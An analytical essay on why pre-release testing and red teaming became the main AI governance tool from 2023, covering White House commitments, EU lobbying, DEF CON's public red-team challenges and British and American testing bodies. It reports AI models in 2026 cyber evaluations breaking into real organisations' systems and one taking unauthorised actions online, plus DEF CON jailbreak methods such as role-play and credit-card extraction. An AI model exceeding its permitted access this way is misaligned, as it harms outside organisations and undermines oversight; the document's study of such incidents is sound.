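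The reply is correct about the law as it stood in 2023. OpenAI could have released GPT-4 without letting ARC test it, so ARC did not relieve it of any duty to prove safety. But campaigners' burden of persuading a legislature to act is separate from the burden of proof the legislature then has to assign. It must decide whether the developer has to prove that a model is safe or the government has to prove that it is dangerous, and evaluations don't settle that choice. Shevlane and colleagues had asked developers to justify each release as safe, which puts at least some of the burden on developers, and voters in AIPI's poll wanted developers to carry it. The history of drug law supports Alfour on this point, because drug companies run expensive trials knowing that they can't sell a new medicine without approval. No AI developer in Britain or the United States faced a rule like that in 2023.

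## The view that testing suited the companies

Critics of the industry say AI companies agreed to tests so readily because the big developers already tested their models, and a promise to continue was much less of a burden than a licence, a liability law or a pause would have been. The researchers' reasons for wanting tests first don't explain this readiness.

### What the companies were already doing

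OpenAI was checking for misuse well before it let outsiders test GPT-4. In a white paper it sent to EU officials in September 2022, it described monitoring the applications customers built on its models and releasing new systems with tight restrictions, which it loosened as it saw how people used them.

Anthropic let ARC test its model Claude in early 2023. In 2022, its researchers had published almost 39,000 attempts by paid testers to get harmful answers out of language models, in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. DeepMind automated similar work in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), using one model to write questions that might provoke another, and collected tens of thousands of offensive replies. Meta reported that more than 350 people had red-teamed Llama 2, which it released on 18 July 2023.

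Most of this work looked for offensive, biased or otherwise harmful answers. Much less of it tested whether a model could break into a server or help someone build a weapon, although Meta's testers asked some questions about weapons and ARC studied self-replication. So by mid-2023 the companies had red teams and were used to working with them, but the dangerous capability evaluations that Shevlane and colleagues wanted were still new.

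### What seven companies promised at the White House

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments on 21 July 2023, after about two months of talks with officials. The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023).

The first commitment was to internal and external red teaming, with particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, tool use, self-replication, and societal risks such as bias. Most of the companies already had internal red teams. The new part was that all seven agreed to let outside experts test their systems before release, as Diamond (2023) reported for CNN in *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*. A commentary from New York University's Stern School of Business also identified the outside testers as new.

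The second was to work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities, and to set up or join a forum for common standards. Five days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI acted on this by launching the Frontier Model Forum, according to Ee and O'Brien in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. Amazon, Meta and Inflection were not among its founders.

The third was to protect unreleased models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft, which companies already had a commercial reason to do. The fourth was to reward outsiders who report flaws, and a company could meet it by adding AI systems to a bug bounty programme it already ran.

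The fifth promise was to help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, for example through watermarks, but it did not cover text. OpenAI had said in 2022 that it could already verify whether its image generator, DALL-E, had made a picture, but a shared promise to build such tools went further.

The sixth commitment was to publish a report on each significant new model, including its limitations and the safety evaluations the company had run. Companies could leave out results about dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. OpenAI had already published such a report, the *GPT-4 System Card*. The seventh was to prioritise research on societal risks such as bias and threats to privacy. The eighth, to build frontier AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, hardly restricted the companies.

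Where the commitments mentioned particular models, they covered only models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and anything else already released. These commitments therefore did not apply to products the companies were already selling, and a company that lagged behind could release a model as capable as GPT-4 without breaking them. The red-teaming commitment applied to major public releases, whereas Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to test before and during training.

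The biggest omission was what companies would do with the results. Ee and O'Brien noted that the text does not explain how red teaming would affect the decision to release a model, or whether outsiders would get to test the version about to go on sale. The text also let each company decide whether to make its weights available for anyone to download, a question on which Meta disagreed with most of the others. O'Brien and Miller (2023), in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements*, added that nobody had specified who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Morar and Trivedi (2023), in *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, objected that the commitments had no deadlines and let companies decide when to consult civil society.

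Many critics thought the companies had simply endorsed their own existing work. Experts said that company practice already reflected the commitments, according to *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*, a New York Times article that ran in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The article called the rules largely "the lowest common denominator" and said the companies agreed to them partly to forestall or shape legislation. In the AI Now Institute's *Top tech firms commit to AI safeguards*, executive director Amba Kak said the list covered problems "comfortable to business as usual". She wanted accountability for bias and invasions of privacy, which researchers had already documented well.

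White House officials conceded that some companies already did some of what they had promised, and that nobody could enforce the rest. They argued that the commitments would still raise standards and serve as a "bridge to regulation". Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff in charge of AI policy, told CNN that outside red teaming would help prepare for government oversight. He thought the technology industry had made a mistake a decade earlier by warding off regulation. Consistent with his account, the companies had agreed to keep their promises until rules on substantially the same issues came into force, but they had not agreed to support such rules.

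The critics are right about internal testing, but their charge is too strong for the whole list of commitments. Although companies risked little by making promises that nobody enforced, they should have found those promises easy to keep if they had already been doing everything they promised. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scores 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 52% overall and only 17% for the security of model weights. Companies may keep good security measures secret, so their real performance could be better. Still, the low scores suggest either that some promises required new work or that companies felt free not to show they had done it.

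### What one release would have cost

The following sums estimate what a developer in 2023 would have spent to test a new model about as thoroughly as OpenAI tested GPT-4. They are based on invented but plausible salaries and fees, because no company has published the cost of such testing.

Fifty outside experts working 40 hours each at $200 an hour would cost $400,000. Ten employees working on the tests for seven months, roughly the time between the end of GPT-4's training and its release, would cost $1.75 million at $300,000 a year each. The total is about $2.15 million.

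A six-month delay could easily cost more. OpenAI first sold access to GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus, a $20-a-month subscription. At that price, a model that attracts 18,000 new subscribers brings in about $2.16 million over six months, and one that attracts a million brings in $120 million. The loss would be smaller if every company had to pause, because customers couldn't go to a rival for a newer model and many would still subscribe when it arrived. A company that paused alone could lose those customers to rivals.

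Under licensing, the delay would depend on the agency, which could also refuse to approve the release. The FDA aims to decide on a standard application for a new drug within ten months, and an AI agency that worked at the same speed would delay a release for longer than the proposed pause.

Liability is harder to price. If the model has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $100 billion in damage, the expected loss is $10 million. But a developer that thinks the chance is one in a million would put it at $100,000. A developer also can't lose more than it owns, however large the disaster.

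| Tool | Staff and fees | Delay | Legal exposure | Lost control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | About $2 million (estimate) | Up to seven months, if testing takes as long as the gap between GPT-4's training and release | No new liability, though claimants may use the results as evidence | Very little, since the developer chooses the testers and decides on release |
| Licensing | The cost of testing, plus an application | Ten months at the FDA's target speed (analogy) | Penalties for releasing a model without a licence | A government can refuse |
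| Liability | Lawyers and insurance (no estimate) | None required | $100,000 to $10 million in expected damages (estimate) | A court can decide afterwards that the developer was careless |
| Six-month pause | Some staff and computers sit idle or move to other work | Six months | Penalties if the pause is law | The developer can't choose when to train |

Testing also causes less delay than the seven months suggest, because OpenAI spent much of that time improving GPT-4 and would have needed some of it anyway.

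Testing isn't clearly cheaper for companies than liability. If the tests cost ten times as much as in this example, a developer that considers disaster very unlikely would expect to pay less under liability. The bigger difference is that voluntary testing leaves the company in control, since it can still release a model after a bad result.

### The duties OpenAI resisted in Europe

OpenAI's lobbying over the EU's AI Act gives better evidence of what companies wanted than their public statements do. The Act puts strict duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk, and in 2022 lawmakers were considering whether general-purpose models such as GPT-3 should count. OpenAI argued against several of the drafts in a white paper that September. The white paper became public in June 2023, when TIME published Perrigo (2023), *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, which reported on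 it.

One draft exempted providers that excluded high-risk uses in their instructions, unless they had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system anyway. OpenAI pointed out that this would reward companies for not looking for possible misuse. It proposed instead to exempt providers that excluded high-risk uses, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse and took reasonable steps against it.

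OpenAI's objection to the draft was sound, but its proposed replacement would have let a company avoid the high-risk duties by doing roughly what OpenAI said it already did. OpenAI was therefore offering its own assessments in place of legal requirements. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told TIME that OpenAI's message was "trust us to self-regulate".

OpenAI was comfortable with checks it ran itself, but it also resisted having to pass a compulsory check before it could update a product. The draft required a new conformity assessment, a formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. OpenAI wanted an exception for changes made to improve safety, provided that nobody could reasonably expect them to do harm. If harm appeared later, the company would withdraw the change and have the system assessed again. OpenAI was reasonably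 concerned that slow approval would delay urgent fixes, but its proposal would have let the developer judge which changes were harmless.

The version of the Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. It gave providers of powerful models a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, another campaign group. OpenAI told TIME that it had written the paper at policymakers' request and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

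OpenAI's influence is hard to tell apart from that of Microsoft, Google and the American government, which were all lobbying in the same direction. In October 2022 the American government called risk-management duties for all providers of general-purpose AI "very burdensome" and in some cases impossible to meet, according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022). It argued that a provider may not know how customers will use its model. The difficulty was real, but the argument was also convenient for a country that was home to most of the leading providers.

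### Evaluators who depend on access

Companies also had influence over the outsiders who tested their models. Alfour complains that developers decide whether and when evaluators get access, and what they must keep confidential. He quotes METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, who said she wouldn't describe the group's work up to then as "actually providing meaningful oversight". METR had worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no formal authorisation to alert anyone if it found something concerning.

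Alfour says insiders have told him they can't publicly criticise AI companies without losing access. His sources are anonymous, so this is hard to check, but the incentive to stay quiet is obvious. He also points out that many evaluators used to work for the companies they test. Barnes was at both DeepMind and OpenAI, and the British safety institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led OpenAI's governance team. Charities and taxpayers pay for tests that, in Alfour's view, serve partly as publicity for the developers.

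Barnes's remark shows that not all evaluators pretended to be independent watchdogs. They answer that voluntary testing prepares for something stronger. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, published a plan that assumes regulations will require external audits and action after a worrying result. A commenter on Alfour's essay defended the exchange of staff, arguing that expertise is rare and financial regulators also hire from the industry they supervise.

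The defence of hiring is fairly convincing, since someone who has never worked with a frontier model would struggle to test one. The answer on access is weaker, because it relies on a future law to fix a problem that affects evaluators' findings today. An evaluator that needs a company's permission can still do useful work, as ARC did with GPT-4. But it can't insist on testing the final version, and a company that dislikes its conclusions can choose a different evaluator next time.

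### Companies that asked for licences

Some companies asked for licensing, which is odd if they only wanted the cheapest and weakest tool. Altman did so in May 2023. O'Brien and Miller reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, endorsed a "licensing regime for highly capable models" on the day of the White House commitments.

Licensing might have suited these companies too. Microsoft could afford lawyers and compliance staff that a start-up could not, and O'Brien and Miller found that experts and smaller competitors worried that costly rules would push smaller companies out. Self-interest could lead a large company to favour licensing as well as testing, so it doesn't by itself explain why testing won.

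Asking for a licensing law also carried little risk, because Congress was nowhere near passing one. The AI Act was much closer to becoming law when OpenAI lobbied to lighten the duties it would impose. This suggests giving more weight to what companies did about specific proposed rules than to what they said about rules in general, though it doesn't prove that Altman or Smith was insincere.

The companies' self-interest also doesn't explain why people who wanted a pause, such as Bengio and the members of PauseAI, supported testing. It explains much better why testing stayed voluntary and why the companies kept control over the results.

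### When testing stopped being cheap

By 2026 the tests themselves could cause harm. That July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 records of its own cyber evaluations and found that three of its models had accessed or interacted with the systems of three real organisations, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026).

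Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But the connection was live because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, and the models treated outside systems as part of the exercise. Two of the organisations didn't know about the intrusions until Anthropic told them. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of lasting harm or stolen sensitive data.

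Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were deliberately run without their usual cyber safeguards for the evaluations. The same post mentions a separate incident, which the British institute reported on 4 August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. In that case the testers had deliberately given it internet access. The institute's report counts somewhat against Alfour's claim that evaluators stay silent, although, as a government body, the institute depends less on any one company's goodwill than a small non-profit does.

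CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models for "several weeks" and briefly stopped its internal ones. It restarted the external tests by 31 August with a new program that detects a model trying to escape, blocks the attempt and alerts a person. Dey reports in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* that the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. At the salary assumed earlier, those engineers would cost $3.75 million a month, well above the estimated bill for testing a whole model in 2023, though only part of their work concerns evaluations. OpenAI went further and slowed much of its model development while it secured its training and testing environments.

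These problems are weak evidence of why companies accepted testing in 2023, since few people then expected a model to break into a real organisation during a test. But they do show that companies don't keep testing only because it is cheap. Anthropic resumed the tests after they had become expensive and embarrassing, and was planning an independent review with METR, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. By then it also needed to reassure regulators, and a company whose models can break into computer systems has its own reasons to measure that ability.

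The companies still had most of the control. Anthropic decided when outsiders had to stop testing its unreleased models and when they could resume. It now requires them to use isolated computers, with no internet access by default, and to watch the model throughout. These precautions are sensible, but they are set by the company being tested. In the United States, government testing also still depended on the companies' consent. That May, officials had signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

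## The view that testing united people who disagreed about the risks

Many people who distrusted the AI companies also supported testing, although they disagreed bitterly about what made AI dangerous. One explanation for the wide support is that people could agree to testing without settling that disagreement first.

The catastrophic-risk camp was most concerned that AI might help someone kill large numbers of people, or that humans might lose control of it. The present-harm camp gave priority to harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination, surveillance and fraud. The two camps clashed over the March 2023 pause letter, which included the question "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Meredith Whittaker, four prominent critics of the industry, replied that the danger had never been AI becoming too powerful. They were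 worried about the "concentration of power in the hands of few people", oppression and environmental damage, according to Umbau's *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype*.

The argument about AI's risks became personal. In *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) report that some critics traced the fear of extinction to eugenics, while some people who feared extinction dismissed concerns about bias as "pet issues". The researchers withheld some references and thanked nobody by name because the subject was so sensitive.

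They also warn that the two camps are a caricature, since plenty of people worry about both sets of harms or belong to neither group. But they think a real disagreement lies behind much of the hostility. The catastrophic-risk camp generally expects that someone will eventually be able to build AI that nobody can control, while the present-harm camp thinks the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible or zero. Someone who thinks it impossible has no reason to support a pause meant to prevent it, but may still want chatbots tested for racist output.

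### One procedure for different harms

Testers can use much the same procedure whichever harm they care about. They choose a harm, try to make the model produce it, judge the answers and count the failures. The table shows how this might work for two very different harms.

| Step | Bias | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a harm | The model treats some groups as worth less than others | The model helps a novice make a dangerous pathogen |
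| Try to produce it | Ask the model to rank job applicants who differ only in their names | Ask the model to fix a failed laboratory procedure |
| Judge the answers | Compare the rankings between groups | Have biologists check whether the advice would work |
| Report the result | How often the ranking changed with the name | How often the advice was correct and useful |

People worried about bias and people worried about weapons skills both want models tested, but the first group cares mostly about behaviour and the second mostly about capability. A model that could write racist abuse but never does passes a test for bias, because the testers want to know how it behaves with ordinary users. A test for weapons skills, like any capability evaluation, doesn't count a refusal as a pass.

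Officials used wording broad enough to cover both groups' concerns. The White House commitments listed bias alongside biological and cyber risks. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, published on the White House website, Mislove (2023) wrote that outside red teaming was useful for safety and security and also for "other key AI risks including bias, discrimination, and privacy". President Biden's executive order mentioned red teaming eight times, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). The order's examples of what red teams might find included both discriminatory outputs and risks from misuse.

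The word "safety" was just as flexible. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) considers defining AI safety research simply as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. A test for racial bias would then be a safety test. The paper finds that this definition conflicts with how many safety researchers and organisations talk about their field. A promise of "safety testing" could therefore please people who expected quite different tests.

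### Agreement without shared reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that people in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on fairly narrow reasons for it, without agreeing on anything fundamental. For example, two judges might both order a factory to stop polluting a river, one because the pollution damages a neighbour's property and the other because nature deserves protection. Sunstein thought these "incompletely theorized" agreements made society more stable and let people show each other respect.

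Support for testing in 2023 partly fits this description, since people could endorse it without saying which harm they feared most. But Sunstein's judges avoid the abstract question and settle the particular case, ordering the factory to stop while still disagreeing about nature. The people who endorsed testing did almost the reverse. They agreed on the fairly abstract idea that labs should test and left the particulars open.

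Bristow and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher John Rawls that fits better here. People can share a concept, such as justice, while holding different conceptions of what it requires. In 2023 the two camps shared the concept of testing but held different conceptions of it.

In 1989, the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer offered another way to understand this kind of cooperation. They studied the early years of a zoology museum in Berkeley, California. Its director wanted specimens to develop his ideas about evolution, amateur collectors wanted to preserve a record of California's wildlife, and trappers wanted to be paid. These groups could work together because they handled the same specimens and recorded them in the same way. Star and Griesemer called such things boundary objects, which are flexible enough for each group to use for its own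 purposes but stable enough for every group to recognise as the same thing.

A company, an official and a campaigner can all use the same test results without having to persuade one another. The company can use them as a list of faults to fix, the official as evidence that somebody is supervising the company, and the campaigner as a reason to ban the product.

### The public test at DEF CON

In August 2023, hackers, students, officials and AI companies took part in a public red-teaming event at DEF CON, a large hacking conference in Las Vegas. Three groups organised it: AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists; SeedAI, which campaigns for wider access to AI; and Humane Intelligence, which assesses AI systems for social harms. Rumman Chowdhury, who led Humane Intelligence and had run Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, was in charge of designing the challenges.

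According to the organisers' own press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* (Business Wire), the models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Microsoft also took part, and Scale AI built the testing platform. The White House science office, the National Science Foundation and the Congressional AI Caucus supported the event.

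AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap* explains that the event almost didn't happen. A few companies were interested before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but none were afterwards. People were posting embarrassing chatbot answers online, and the companies' lawyers and communications staff saw the hackers as part of the same problem. By the end of January, the organisers had decided to cancel. Then they ran a successful trial with students in March, and the White House science office took an interest because the event matched its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles for protecting the public from harmful AI. In the negotiations that followed, the organisers agreed to hide which company had made each model and to wait six months before disclosing what participants found.

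Each group had its own reason to take part, much as Star and Griesemer had found at the museum. AI Village wanted more people to learn about the security of machine learning. SeedAI wanted to give a say to people the industry usually ignored, and helped bring 220 community college students. The White House wanted to put its principles into practice, and the companies would get data they could use to improve their models.

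Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with the models. Each participant had 50 minutes to attempt as many of the 21 challenges as possible. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, give the wording of each. One challenge was to extract a hidden credit card number. In others, participants had to get the model to say that some groups of people were less valuable than others, invent a law, defend human rights violations, or explain how to spy on someone. In one security challenge, the model played a systems administrator and the participant had to talk it into granting administrator rights.

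Participants submitted 6,384 conversations in which they thought they had succeeded, and judges accepted 2,702 of them. That is about 15% of all conversations and 42% of those submitted, though the slides say 45%. These rates don't measure how often the models would fail in ordinary use, because the participants were trying to make them fail.

The organisers had put bias near the centre of the event, but the participants spent most of their time on other things. The three challenges most directly about unequal treatment of groups (negative biases, stereotypes and "overcorrection" for minorities) attracted 1,684 conversations in total, fewer than the 2,350 for the credit card challenge alone. The hackers may have preferred a puzzle with a clear answer.

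OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the main findings of the final report. The most successful attacks looked much like ordinary use, such as asking the model to play a role or write a story. Users who sounded like authorities on a subject could get the model to agree with false claims, so someone might mislead a chatbot by accident and then believe its answer. The models usually matched the harmfulness of what the user had written, calmed the conversation in a few cases, and did not push users towards more extreme views.

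The report could not show which company's model was safest, because the data did not identify the companies. A comparison would have been unfair anyway, because some companies had supplied research models with little safety training and others had supplied systems with extra layers of protection. Employees of Cohere and Google, two of the companies tested, helped write the report, although it describes its analysis as independent.

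None of the 21 challenges concerned weapons of mass destruction or a model's ability to copy itself. This was reasonable, because the organisers wanted challenges suitable for teenagers and it would be dangerous to invite thousands of strangers to extract instructions for a bioweapon. But the event united hackers, officials, companies and people concerned about social harms without testing for what the catastrophic-risk camp feared most. ARC's tasks for GPT-4 covered self-replication but not bias. People called both exercises red teaming, but neither covered the risks the other camp wanted to know about.

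The groups did share some tools later. In August 2024 DEF CON hosted a second event, where 495 participants tested a single model from the Allen Institute for AI (*To Err is AI*, 2024). CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) reports that they used Inspect, software that the British safety institute had built. This time, findings could at least change the model's documentation. Participants earned cash if they showed that the documentation needed to disclose a flaw, and a panel decided how to revise it.

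### Objections from both camps

Some people concerned with AI's present harms never accepted testing as sufficient. AI Now Institute's *Algorithmic Accountability* (2023) argues that governments and companies were rapidly building audits into regulations and voluntary frameworks despite serious unresolved concerns about audits.

One concern is who does the auditing. Researchers distinguish between first-party audits by the company itself, second-party audits by paid contractors, and third-party audits by independent outsiders. DEF CON came close to a third-party audit, but the outsiders needed the companies' permission and had to test anonymized models.

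Another problem is that an audit treats harm as a fault in the software. If an audit finds that a face-recognition system makes more mistakes with Black faces, the company can fix the error rate and sell a better system to the police, but people who object to police surveillance are no better off. The DEF CON challenges had a similar limit. The slides match them to only four of the Blueprint's five principles, leaving out the principle that people should be able to opt out of an automated system and reach a human. No prompt can test that, because it depends on the organisation using the model.

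In September 2026, AI Now's co-executive director, Amba Kak, was still calling for "a structure that doesn't rely on this industry's permission to do its job", according to the institute's list of press coverage. Alfour, who fears extinction, makes almost the same complaint about evaluators' need for access. Testing therefore had both supporters and opponents in each camp, and the opponents' reasons were surprisingly similar.

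Research on the catastrophic-risk camp itself raises a different challenge. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) argues that people interested in effective altruism (a movement to do the most good with limited resources), the long-term future and human extinction have merged into one community with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. The paper examines the community's web forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. Members of the community have spread into technology companies, universities and policy organisations, and policymakers in Europe and America have turned to them for solutions.

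This suggests that testing for dangerous capabilities may have won through one community's influence, with little compromise between the camps. Ahmed and colleagues think outsiders can't evaluate the community's claims to knowledge until they understand how it combines those claims with moral convictions. That applies to tests, since someone has to decide that self-replication is worth testing for before anyone can run the test. But they studied how the community sustains itself, not why governments chose testing. Their account also doesn't fit DEF CON well, because Chowdhury led the design there and the challenges followed a document about civil rights.

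### Whether the camps agreed

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,770 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety and found that both fields wanted more rigorous evaluations. Ethics researchers wanted them mainly to make outcomes fairer, while safety researchers were more concerned with unreliable performance, misuse and models that people can't control. Ethics researchers often involved the people affected by a system in their work, and safety researchers almost never did.

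Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call one possible relationship between the fields "compartmentalized coexistence". Groups share conferences and committees, divide up the work and avoid hard questions, which produces "an appearance of unity without substantive integration". They don't apply the term to the 2023 agreement on testing, but it describes it well. One camp could have bias tests and the other weapons tests without either having to say which should come first if there was money for only one.

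Safety papers have become more like ethics papers over the years. This is hopeful, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that part of the recent change may come from researchers writing with the same AI tools. They also compared only titles and abstracts, which show little about how deeply a researcher engages with the other field.

Governments could easily keep one kind of test without the other, as Britain later showed. When it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said that the institute would not focus on bias, though testing for cyber and weapons risks continued. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, complained that this would leave harms to people and society unaddressed. Political priorities had changed since 2023, so the decision doesn't prove that the earlier support was insincere. But the present-harm camp could point to no agreement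 that required governments to test for both.

In 2023, both camps agreed that companies should let outsiders examine their models and should not be trusted to judge them alone, but they disagreed about what the outsiders should look for. This agreement helps explain why testing met so little resistance, but it explains much less about why testing was chosen over the alternatives. Bristow and colleagues found that both camps wanted strong regulation and supported many of the same policies. Liability could also have served both camps, since a job applicant rejected by a biased model and a hospital attacked with an AI-written virus could each sue the developer without agreeing on which harm was worse.

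## The view that testing suited governments with few technical staff

In June 2023, the British government's technology department employed about 1,500 people, one of whom was a frontier AI researcher. It could not have judged applications for AI licences, but it could set up a small team, borrow experts from non-profits and ask companies to let the team test their models. On this view, governments chose testing because they lacked state capacity, meaning the staff, money, expertise and legal powers to carry out a more demanding policy.

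### What the two governments had in early 2023

The only researcher was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience and had paused his PhD to join the department in April. He appears in the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the team Britain set up to fix the shortage. The taskforce's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, quoted what Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had said about AI in May: "there's no one in the government who could get it right."

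The US government had far more technical staff. Government Executive's *Can NIST get it all done?* (2024) reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's main agency for measurement and technical standards, had about 3,400 employees. In its budget submission to Congress, NIST (2023) put its funding for that fiscal year at about $1.63 billion. But NIST's scientists work on everything from aircraft altimeters to encryption. Of the increases it requested for 2024, the closest to frontier AI was $20 million and 43 posts for "critical and emerging technologies". In May 2023, its director, Laurie Locascio, was still planning a public working group on generative AI, according to Nextgov's *Setting Emerging Tech’s Standards Dominates NIST’s 2024 Goals* (2023).

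Neither country had a law that required developers to submit unreleased models for inspection, so officials who wanted to see a model early had to ask. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that, until recently, governments learned about a new cutting-edge model only when the company announced it or chose to tell them beforehand.

### Why testing was within reach

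By September 2023, leading companies had promised the Taskforce "deep model access", so Britain could begin without a new statute. The Taskforce could also use others' existing work. It planned to assess risks just beyond the current frontier with ARC Evals, whose researchers had tested GPT-4, and to study cyber risks with the security firm Trail of Bits. It brought in the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to help develop tests for social harms.

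Testing also gave ministers something to announce every couple of months. In 2023, Britain announced the Taskforce in April, its chair in June, its first partners in September and a permanent institute in October. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and negotiators were still arguing over it when the Bletchley summit opened in November 2023.

Governments had a better reason than convenience to start with testing, which offered a way to learn sooner what harm AI might do. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* relates the new testing bodies in Britain, the United States and Singapore to the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to control when it is new, but nobody knows yet what harm it will do, and by the time people know, it is much harder to change.

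Governments also had knowledge that the companies lacked. They had few machine-learning researchers, but they employed people who knew a great deal about weapons. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, argued that only governments could run evaluations related to national security, because these tests need very sensitive information and private testers might get into legal trouble for running them (Donelan (2023), *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). An obvious example, though not one she gives, is checking whether a model's recipe for a nerve agent would work.

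### How Britain's Taskforce became an institute

Britain set aside the money before deciding to spend it on testing. The UK government's press release of 24 April, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, describes a Foundation Model Taskforce that would give the country its own AI capabilities and encourage businesses and public services to adopt the technology. The plan included safety, but the £100 million was for computing infrastructure and buying AI for public services. Ministers modelled the team on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought COVID-19 vaccines very quickly.

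By June, when ministers appointed Hogarth, they were putting safety research first. They gave him the same kind of delegated authority that the Vaccine Taskforce had, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. In September they renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce, and Hogarth described its mission as building a research team that could "evaluate risk at the frontier of AI". He wrote that a neutral third party should develop the tests for this, because otherwise companies would be marking their own homework.

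Hogarth found hiring the hardest part. Pay for machine-learning researchers had "ballooned", and the leading companies also offered prestige and the chance to learn, according to Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*. He appealed to candidates' sense of public service and hired people from DeepMind, Microsoft and several safety non-profits.

On 26 October, a week before the summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that the Taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said Britain would not "rush to regulate" and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand. He said the government was instead building the ability to evaluate models.

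*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding document for the institute, gave it three jobs: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to carry out safety research, and to share information with other governments, companies and the public. The institute would test for misuse, harm to society, weak safeguards and loss of control. It was not a regulator, so it would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model, and its evaluations would not be pass/fail tests.

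The institute also had no right to access the models it was supposed to test. The government admitted that the work would "depend on access to frontier AI systems". Companies had promised the Taskforce this access, but ministers could only say that they would seek the same for the institute.

### The testing rules in Executive Order 14110

President Biden went a little further than Sunak with his executive order of 30 October 2023, which compelled some companies to report to the government. An executive order can only use powers that the Constitution or Congress has already given the president, so Biden needed an existing law.

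Biden's reporting rules relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Donald Trump had used it in 2020 to make General Motors produce ventilators. Biden used the government's power under the Act to demand information from companies.

Ho, Martin and Tagal explain in *The Law of Evaluation* (2026) that, under the order, the Commerce Department had to require developers of the most powerful models to share their red-teaming results, and NIST had to write guidance on how to do the red teaming. According to Belfield, companies also had to report planned frontier training runs, the measures protecting those runs and the model's weights, large data centres, and large computing jobs for foreign customers.

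The rules applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or individual calculations. Belfield puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, a fifth of the threshold. In September 2024, he still described training runs at the threshold as larger than any yet carried out. The order was therefore aimed at the next generation of models, much like the White House commitments.

This arrangement required little work from the government's own staff. Companies did the testing and sent in the results, while NIST wrote the instructions. A company whose model did badly had to report it but could still release the model. If Biden had wanted officials to approve each release, he would have needed a staff of testers and almost certainly a new law.

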